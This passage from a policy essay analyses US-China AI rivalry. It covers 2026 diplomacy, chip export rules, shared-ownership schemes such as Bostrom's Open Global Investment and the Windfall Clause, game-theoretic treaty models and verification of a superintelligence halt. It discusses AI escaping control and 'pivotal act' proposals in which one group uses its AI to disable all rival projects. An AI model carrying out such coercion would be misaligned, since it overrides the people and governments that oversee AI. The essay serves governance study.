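Reassurance could still fail at realistic levels of doubt, because leaders do not calculate probabilities this precisely and may react to one alarming event. China could also exploit American worries about war by demanding commitments unrelated to its survival. Patell and Guest would limit the promise to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but the two governments disagree about what sovereignty covers, most obviously over Taiwan.

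### Protection as an alternative to trust

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, AGI Rideout, that depends less on what rivals believe. The United States would prepare to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it took, and keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would make American AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

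Better protection for American data centres would make attacking them less useful, but it would not reduce China's fear of American AI. A strong defence can even look like preparation for an attack, because a state that could block retaliation would have less to fear from striking first. That concern helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences. Rideout would probably be more stabilising if both countries could protect themselves, since neither would then have to rely on the other's promises.

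Mazarr combines protection with reassurance in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, whereas Patell and Guest want the leading state to promise not to use its AI to destroy a rival. The United States would also have to show restraint in using new abilities. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would add better intelligence about foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and preparations across society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI that escapes control. Each country would keep the ability to retaliate, so neither could expect to get away with a surprise attack.

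The investment could undermine the reassurance, because a country that wants only to keep up may look to its rivals like one trying to pull ahead. American officials also say openly that they want to stay ahead. Mazarr's strategy is best suited to gradual progress. If one country suddenly gained a very large lead, its rival might not have time to build the defences it needed. Restraint is intended for that case, but that is also when the rival would find it hardest to believe.

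### What the United States and China did in 2026

The American and Chinese governments agreed in May to hold talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks could teach Washington about China's progress and weaknesses. That would be useful, but joining talks partly to gather intelligence does not prove a government's restraint. China could also misread the invitation. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators believed that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

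At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Both governments confirmed this, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with its next meeting due by November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it does not limit what either country can do with its AI.

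On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from foreign data centres to get around limits on buying American chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies.

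The US restriction on China's remote access to AI chips could matter a great deal. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign computing could supply a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the restriction violated understandings between the two countries' leaders. The American government said it closed a loophole in existing controls.

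The Shenzhen meeting then appeared to produce a significant limit on military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent is the only source for this account, which was reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

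Chinese accounts are vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The remark does not mention armed forces and could equally refer to civilian AI, such as a chatbot.

Bessent's words also leave room for disagreement about what the agreement covers. In the same interview he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which covers far more than launching a major operation. If the agreement applies only to the launch, a general could approve an attack and leave every later decision to machines. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. By Patell and Guest's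 standards it is close to cheap talk, since either government could break an unpublished promise with little consequence.

The United States sacrificed more with the chip restrictions, which reduced American companies' sales and put a trade truce at risk, but they did not signal restraint. They are compatible with restraint, since a state can keep its lead and still promise not to abuse it, but they give China more reason to expect that the United States will get far ahead. If China's estimate of that chance rose from 50 to 70 per cent in the earlier example, the overall chance of domination would rise from about 9 per cent to about 12, cancelling the benefit of the reassurance.

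Treasury Secretary Bessent had pressed for the incident channel in September, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that his department and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule and directed its release. China therefore cannot easily dismiss the restrictions as the work of officials who oppose the talks. Bessent saw no contradiction between the two policies, and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

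China responded mildly. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027 and is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. It would therefore be a mistake to credit China's restraint to American reassurance. The restraint also fits Mazarr's view that China's leaders do not yet expect a sudden strategic defeat, in which case the theory has not had a hard test.

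Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, gave the clearest assurance on 1 December, when he said that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" or regime change. This addresses the fear that Patell and Guest consider most dangerous, although Colby was speaking about American policy in general, not AI. He also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that military contacts had been growing, with talks in November on crisis communications and avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

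Much of the reassurance between the United States and China depends on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office, and a rival worried about changing intentions would ask what happens after that. A written agreement would have a better chance of lasting. The American and Chinese militaries have been working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but The Korea Times reports that progress has been slow because officials in Washington disagree about it.

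## Would sharing ownership and gains remove the motive to fight?

China might tolerate American superintelligence, even without trusting American promises, if China owned part of the company that built it. Proposals for this kind of sharing are older than the current AI race, and so is the opposite proposal, that one group should build superintelligence first and stop everyone else from doing so.

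### A design that nobody would need to fight over

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that engineers who could give a superintelligence any goal should have it do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky's system would apply the same reasoning to everyone alive. It would predict how people's wishes would change if they knew more and had longer to think, and act only where the predicted wishes strongly agreed. The majority would not always prevail, since a firm preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one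 held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about.

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the system's starting design, so the programmers would have no more say than anyone else. He tested the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear getting it wrong. They consider what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, so they would tell him to rely on what he would believe if he were wiser, and to include the whole world. He would give them the same advice. Two groups that detest each other's values could agree on one design because each expects wiser people to share its views.

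The argument does not cover people who simply want power or have no doubts about their own judgement. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over.

Governments would probably still have a motive to fight, because giving everyone equal weight takes influence from anyone who now has more than an equal share. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people but a quarter of its economic output, and China's ruling party would have only the combined weight of its individual members. Each government would also have to trust a system whose conclusions might match nothing that people currently say they want. Yudkowsky himself thought that even a good future would contain something that would horrify people today. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, reserves the idea for people who are extremely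 confident that they can give an AI complicated goals, a confidence no developer can claim today.

### One group stops all the others

LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, defines a "pivotal act" as a good event that decisively wins the struggle to survive advanced AI, or makes winning far more likely. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term spread in about 2020 and 2021, and many people use it without having read the original, much stricter definition. In the debate about conflict, the term usually means one group using its AI to shut down every other AI project.

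The argument for doing this is that a badly designed AGI could kill everyone, and that someone will eventually build one unless the first group to build a safe AGI stops the others. That group could, for example, destroy the specialised chips on which AI runs. Yudkowsky used this example to show how drastic the act would have to be. He argued that any AI able to prevent every other project from succeeding would be powerful enough to do harm.

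The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts most of this but not the conclusion. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that means to sabotage its competitors has to hire people willing to do that, and some of them will leave and talk. Competitors will then fear for their property and even their safety, so they will hurry and take more risks. Inside the company, colleagues will suspect each other of disloyalty, and once they have a powerful system they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

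Critch thinks a developer should instead show influential outsiders what its systems can do and help them regulate the technology. He wants humanity to have ways of destroying the hardware of a runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan how to do it.

In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a critic replied that what counts is whether such a plan would still work better than the alternatives, despite the problems it would cause. Getting governments to agree might be far harder than acting alone. Critch's next essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, therefore described a network that disables computers running rogue AI, which many states and companies could each help build. Yudkowsky asked who would control this network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about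 burning chips to be frank about how frightening any such plan is.

Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work among many governments would not remove the coercion. But in his questions he does not answer Critch's point about fear. A government that helps build a network knows roughly what the network will do, whereas one that discovers a company's secret plan to disable its computers has a reason to strike first. Some supporters of pivotal acts say the group that carries one out should only end the immediate danger and then leave decisions about the future to a fair process. But the group's rivals could not check that it would give up its power afterwards.

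### When sharing is worth more than winning

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian goal alignment* (2024) that the prospect of vastly greater resources can make greed and conflict less attractive, even though one side can still increase its share only at the other's expense. In a 2018 talk, Drexler imagined that humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. Cooperating would then be a safer way than fighting to become much better off.

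The argument relies on extra wealth mattering less to those who already have a lot. Economists often represent this with a logarithm, so that every doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. If total resources double, a state that keeps its half gains 0.69 on this scale. Taking 90 per cent of the total would add another 0.59, nearly as much as it gained from growth. If resources grow a thousandfold, keeping half gains it 6.9, while taking 90 per cent still adds only 0.59. Drexler accepts that the temptation to take more remains strong when growth is moderate.

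Fighting also carries the risk of losing. Suppose two states can divide a total equally or fight over it. For simplicity, the winner gets all of it and the loser keeps 0.1.

1. If the total is 2, peace gives each state 1, which is worth 0 on the logarithmic scale. Winning is worth 0.69 and losing −2.30. A state with probability p of winning gains by attacking if 0.69p − 2.30(1 − p) is more than 0, so it needs a chance above 77 per cent.
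2. If the total is 100, peace gives each state 50, worth 3.91. Winning is worth 4.61 and losing is still worth −2.30. The state now needs a chance above 90 per cent.
3. If the state cares only about its share, peace is worth a half, winning is worth 1 and losing practically nothing. It gains by attacking whenever its chance is above 50 per cent, whatever the total.

| What the state values | Total | Peace | Winning | Losing | Attack pays above |
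|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth, by its logarithm | 2 | 0 | 0.69 | −2.30 | 77% |
| Wealth, by its logarithm | 100 | 3.91 | 4.61 | −2.30 | 90% |
| Its share of the total | 2 or 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Abundance therefore makes peace more attractive to a state that wants to be rich, but not to one that cares only about being ahead of others. Governments want both, but their armies matter mainly in comparison with other armies, so a government that fears for its survival will behave more like the second kind of state.

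Even for a state that wants wealth, the threshold rises only because losing becomes so much worse than sharing. If the winner always left the loser 5 per cent of the total, the loser would keep 0.1 out of 2 or 5 out of 100, and the threshold would be 77 per cent in both cases. A reputation for generosity in victory could make war less frightening. A larger prize can also make war more tempting. If a state valued every unit of wealth equally and fighting cost it 0.5, raising the total from 2 to 100 would lower the threshold from 75 to 50.5 per cent.

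All of this assumes a state that keeps the peace will receive its half. No government currently has such a claim on a rival's AI industry.

### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants to create such claims with ordinary company shares. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he argues that existing company and property law would be sturdier and quicker to use than an institution invented for the purpose. He thinks the current situation already roughly resembles his model, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. Supporting the model could therefore mean resisting changes such as nationalisation as much as making others.

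His fullest example is a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp.

1. It sells shares to people, pension funds and governments all over the world, including governments that the United States regards as rivals. There might be a limit for each country, such as 20 per cent.
2. All shares pay out profits, but they come in classes with different voting rights. A Class A share might carry 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that accept a set of rules on responsible AI could buy the others. Founders and other important parties might also receive Class C shares.
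3. Charities and other organisations that exist to benefit humanity ideally own a significant part of the company.
4. The host government regulates it as it would any company. It can ban an unsafe product, halt development until the company meets safety standards, and vet staff to keep out spies.
5. The host government also gives up some of its power. It promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares, preferably in laws and treaties.
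6. The company places many of its data centres abroad, so that no single government can seize everything.

If the United States wanted only one such company, it could subsidise AGI Corp, hold back its competitors and let AGI Corp buy them. A company with a long lead could stop to test its systems without being overtaken. With several companies, competition would pass more of the gains to customers, and investors could buy shares in all of them. Bostrom does not choose between one company and several.

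He also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly. Officials might then need to meet the company's leaders regularly, place their own people inside the company or form a partnership with it. Such a partnership would be close to soft nationalisation, and he says investors would need extra protection against it.

Bostrom expects shared ownership to reduce conflict in two ways. Rival states would have an alternative to racing or sabotage, and rich and influential people in every country would lose money if their government attacked or seized the company. Multinational firms already use a similar approach when they build in countries with unreliable courts, where they bring in prominent local families as co-investors. He thinks shares might make rivals' own AGI projects somewhat smaller or less urgent, but would not persuade rivals to abandon them today.

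The earlier example of a preventive war gives a rough idea of how large a share the declining state would need. It expected 4 from attacking and only 1 from peace, because its rival could keep the entire prize from the next year onwards. If it owned a secure fraction s of those later prizes, peace would be worth 1 + 9s. Peace would match the value of attacking only if s were a third, well above Bostrom's illustrative limit of 20 per cent. A fifth would be enough if the declining state lost 2.2 from fighting instead of 1. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that shares would work best alongside something else that increases the losses from war.

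### Does a share bring control?

Under Bostrom's share classes, an investor's share of the profits can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Suppose AGI Corp issues 900 Class A shares, 90 Class B and 10 Class C, which together carry 11,800 votes. A foreign government that owned 200 Class A shares would receive 20 per cent of the profits but have less than 2 per cent of the votes, while the owners of the 10 Class C shares would have 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom chose the voting ratios only as an illustration and hopes that many people will hold votes as well as profits. But he also suggests that the United States could offer Class C shares to countries that help it restrict its rivals' access to chips, a condition China would be unlikely to meet.

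Under American law, a government committee can already block a foreign stake in a sensitive company or restrict the investor's voting rights and access to information. The purest form of Bostrom's model would need exceptions to such rules and to sanctions.

Votes also give shareholders little power over the host government. When the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, a foreign shareholder would have kept its stake in the company but lost access to the company's best products. Bostrom concedes that the host government might restrict sales in this way, and that rivals might therefore build their own AGI even if they trusted the United States to respect their property. Dividends could compensate China for lost exports, but they would not give its army equivalent AI.

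A foreign government would have some influence even without votes. It could regulate the company's products at home and, if the company had a legal duty to benefit the public, sue it in an American court for neglecting that duty. Ordinary investors would have less influence. Many own shares through funds, which vote on their behalf, and three American fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Bostrom compares this arrangement to electing representatives, although investors who dislike how a fund votes can usually do little except move their money.

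### Could the host government take the shares back?

Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be more vulnerable to seizure than a weapons manufacturer, because it might make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame it for destroying jobs. A promise not to seize foreign shareholders' stakes therefore has the same commitment problem as a promise of restraint. A later Congress could repeal a law that protected those stakes, and a later president might withdraw from a treaty that did.

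Governments have broken this kind of promise during conflicts. In the First World War, the United States seized the American business of Bayer, a German drug company, and sold it to an American firm. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Many people would defend both decisions, but a Chinese official deciding whether to buy shares in AGI Corp would notice that foreign property became less secure during conflicts.

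The American government can seize Chinese shares in an American company, so those shares give China a reason to behave well but give the United States much less of one. The escrow that Patell and Guest describe gives the leading state such a reason, because that state puts its own property in someone else's hands. The threat of loss can also fail to restrain the investor, as when Russia invaded Ukraine with much of its reserves still in Western countries.

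Bostrom proposes stronger protections to correct this imbalance. A foreign country could seize the data centres on its territory if the United States broke its word. Other governments could also hold keys to switches inside American data centres. For example, nine countries might each send a regular signed message, and the centres would run as long as at least four messages arrived. The centres would stop only if at least six countries withheld their messages. If the switches worked, they would give shareholders real power. But American engineers could try to remove them before a seizure, and six hostile governments could use them for blackmail.

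Investors inside the United States are perhaps a more practical defence, because they vote and lobby there. But their influence might protect the company too well. A senator whose savings depend on AGI Corp has the same reason to oppose an expensive safety rule as to oppose confiscation.

Bostrom usually answers such objections by comparing his model with the realistic alternatives. Foreigners would own none of a nationalised American project and might be unable to buy into a private company. This is a good argument for letting them invest, but a much weaker argument that investment would prevent a war.

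### People with nothing to invest

Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, and again compares it with nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shares is 0.90 to 0.92. A nationalised project owned equally by all Americans, and only by them, would score 0.96 because it would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity.

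The comparison favours open investment, but both figures describe extreme inequality. The lower figure measures share ownership rather than voting power, and Class C shares could concentrate control much further. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, but those with the poorest members would usually have the least to spend.

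The Windfall Clause would help people who own no shares. An AI company would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. The money would go to humanity in general, with particular attention to people harmed by the technology. The EA Forum credits Bostrom with the idea, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law allows such a promise because the profits are so unlikely that it would probably cost shareholders little. In return, the company might gain goodwill, attract idealistic staff and face less political hostility.

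The sums shared would be modest until profits became very large. Suppose a company promised to give away a fifth of any profits above 1 per cent of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. If the company earned $2.4 trillion in a year, it would give away $240 billion, or about $29 for each person on Earth. That could pay for a great deal of medicine in poor countries, but it would not replace anyone's wages.

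A company might also change its mind about sharing its profits as they came closer. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025, and the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the shares instead. Those shares may be worth more than the returns above the cap would have been, but the people who were supposed to benefit had no say in the exchange.

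OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed other ways to share the gains. In 2021 he proposed taxing large American companies each year in their own shares, which would go into a fund that would pay every adult citizen. In 2024 he suggested giving everyone a slice of computing power to use, sell or donate. The fund would do nothing for foreigners, so it might calm displaced American workers without reassuring China. Computing power would be useful to people anywhere, but whoever owned the data centres could cut them off.

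Payments of any kind leave the recipients dependent on whoever makes them. Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection to replacing wages with a state income. Shares that people owned outright would be harder to take away than a yearly donation, because a government would have to confiscate them openly and other shareholders would have reason to object.

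## Could an international body or treaty govern advanced AI?

A treaty could oblige countries to slow AI development, provided each government expected to do better by keeping it than by cheating. Shares in an AI company would give a rival government income without creating that obligation.

### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the race to AGI as a game between two countries. Each country develops AGI either at a steady pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to develop it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the steady one still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as war, misuse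 or loss of control.

Accelerating against a steady rival raises a country's expected reward by (½ − x)(A − B), so it is worthwhile whenever this exceeds the shared danger, c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is a quarter, the gain is 20, and accelerating is worthwhile only if c is less than 20.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a steady pace | 60 each | 60 each |
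| Only one accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If the danger lowers a country's payoff by 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. They would not keep an unenforced promise to hold back. If the danger lowers the payoff by 30, a country gains by accelerating only when its rival does, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable.

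In the second case, a country should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If the harm from the danger were 60, being one-third sure would be enough. Katzke and Futerman use this kind of reasoning to argue that a treaty on superintelligence could work even if verification were far from perfect, because a race would be so much worse than restraint.

However, both governments have to see the danger. If one rates the harm at 30 and the other at 10, the second will accelerate regardless, and the first will then do the same. Even a frightened government might race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead. To change that decision, a treaty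 would have to lower the chance that China builds one if America holds back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with AGI possibly arriving in any of them. Countries can then punish cheating by accelerating in return, which makes restraint possible even when the loss from the danger is only 10. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, and that profits before it arrives are the same whether a country accelerates or holds back. A country that cheats secretly gains 20 if AGI arrives before its rival finds out, but brings on the danger either way. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before discovery, which would take about seven years of secrecy. If the yearly chance were 50 per cent, just over one year would be enough. Inspectors would therefore need to detect cheating much faster as AGI came closer.

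Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, the United States and China can choose sabotage. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage, and repeating the game makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. The two RAND models differ on the effect of repetition, but in both, shared danger is what could make a treaty worth keeping.

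### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that the United States stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had once a system of international control was working. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

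The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then settle the details of control. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would have kept their monopoly throughout the transition while foreign inspectors learned about Soviet mines and factories. Moscow also expected to lose most votes at the United Nations, so it would not give up its veto. The Americans feared that once they had destroyed their bombs, the Soviet Union would refuse to admit inspectors.

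Each side therefore asked the other to take the larger risk first. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. It might have failed even with a better sequence of steps, since Stalin was already building a bomb.

Negotiators of an AI treaty would start from a somewhat easier position, because no country yet has a superintelligence to surrender. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and China would have to admit inspectors. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to help an enemy. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, since a project to build it would look different from ordinary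 AI and could occupy separate data centres. That separation would be harder to maintain if the same model served hospitals, software companies and the army.

### Four designs

| Design | Members | Powers | Verification | A state outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Any state, including rivals | Sets safety standards, inspects and orders audits | Declarations, visits, cameras and seals | Can develop AI unless others cut off its chips |
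| Joint laboratory, like CERN | States that pay for it, or leading developers | Builds the most advanced models itself | Members' own staff work inside | Gets no models, and may build its own |
| Shared enterprise, like Intelsat | States or their companies, with votes by investment | Builds AI and sells access to it | Owners' representatives and auditors | Can buy access or start a competitor |
| Halt treaty | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Bans large training runs and some research | Chip tracking, inspectors, spying and whistleblowers | Loses access to chips, then faces sanctions and perhaps sabotage |

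In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an inspectorate to oversee any project above a certain level of ability or computing power. According to Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor" în cursa AI*, the inspectorate could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their release. States already accept intrusive monitoring by the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The world has lived with those exceptions, but even one might be too many if a single superintelligence could escape control.

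A joint laboratory would remove the competition between its members. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has 25 member states with one vote each, publishes its results and does no military work. An AI laboratory could hardly publish the design of a superintelligence, so its members would have to trust one another with a secret that any of them could use alone. Some proposals would also make the joint laboratory the only one allowed to do such work. Hadshar and Davidson's objection to a single American project would then apply to the whole world, although several governments would share control.

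Intelsat began in 1964, when the United States and ten other countries agreed to run communications satellites as a business. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American company Comsat started with about 61 per cent, which made the arrangement attractive to Washington. Over 100 countries eventually joined, but the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist peacefully, but a second superintelligence project would mean a race. The Intelsat model gives ownership mainly to states and their chosen companies, unlike Bostrom's Open Global Investment, so a treaty could bind the owners directly.

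### A treaty to stop

Proposals for a halt go back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* set out a draft moratorium. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by MIRI researchers. It would put the United States and China in charge of a council where each has a veto. The halt could last decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems.

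The treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

1. Developers may train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without permission.
2. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
3. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. This is slightly less than DeepSeek used for a leading model released in late 2024.
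4. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

The limits work together. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, the same chips could train a model as capable as one the proposal would ban today, and do it in about 27 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, while allowing work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

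They accept that this would sacrifice useful technology, end the American lead and give governments surveillance powers they could abuse. They argue that the current race is worse, since it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

The claim that a treaty is needed is separate from the claim that superintelligence is dangerous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and finds that the book argues for the danger much more fully than it argues that a treaty is the best response or that states must enact one now. Scher and colleagues offer some reasons for haste: chips are spreading, and once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must monitor everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. These are good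 reasons to prepare early, but they do not show that a halt would last for decades.

### What inspectors could count

Large data centres and new chips are relatively easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a small number of factories, though China is developing its own supply chain.

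Chips already in use are harder to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching suppliers' records and infrared images, and checking building plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Inspectors must then find out what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as a separate task from locating them, and adds the task of confirming that a developer's safety tests are genuine.

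An algorithm leaves much less to inspect. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. But a small group with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. Even large secret programmes can survive for years. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments fully understood the programme only after scientists defected.

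The table summarises how ready the tools were in late 2025, based mainly on Scher and colleagues' assessment.

| What inspectors need to know | Main tools | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images and electricity use | Usable now |
| Where new chips go | Monitoring of factories and sales | Feasible, but nobody runs such a system |
| Where existing chips are | Compulsory reports, spying and inspections | Incomplete |
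| Whether chips are training a new model | Resident inspectors, power and network measurements | Possible on site, while remote devices are probably easy to bypass |
| Whether existing models are doing banned research | Monitoring of how people use them | Uncertain, and harder as models improve |
| Whether anyone has found a better algorithm | Interviews, spying and whistleblowers | Weak against small groups |

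Until remote monitoring improves, chip owners would have to admit inspectors permanently or switch their chips off. Scher and colleagues thought their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once. They also judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously do enough AI research to need close monitoring. That judgement becomes less reliable with each new generation of models.

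### Would enforcement provoke a war?

An inspectorate's findings would pose little threat to the United States or China, because each could veto Security Council action against itself. Weaker states have more to fear. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations, and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had planned the attack well before the finding, which helped to justify it but did not cause it. A similar finding about AI could give a hostile state a pretext for an attack, especially if the inspectorate could not impose peaceful penalties itself.

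The danger from a joint laboratory depends almost entirely on who its members are. If China and the United States both belonged, neither would need to attack it to avoid being overtaken. If only the United States and its allies belonged, China would see it as a stronger version of the American project it already feared. A member might also leave with the staff and knowledge to continue alone, which would give the others a reason to act quickly.

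A shared enterprise could survive without threatening anyone, since outsiders would be free to buy its services or compete with it. It is the least likely of the four to start a war through enforcement, but it does the least to stop a war that begins over a rival project.

The halt treaty faces the opposite problem, because it works only if nobody anywhere builds superintelligence. Members could respond to an outsider's project with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to disrupting it. Together, the United States and China could probably stop most countries by withholding chips. That would be much safer than bombing a data centre in a nuclear state such as North Korea, though economic pressure can provoke attacks too. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941, months after an American embargo cut off most of its oil.

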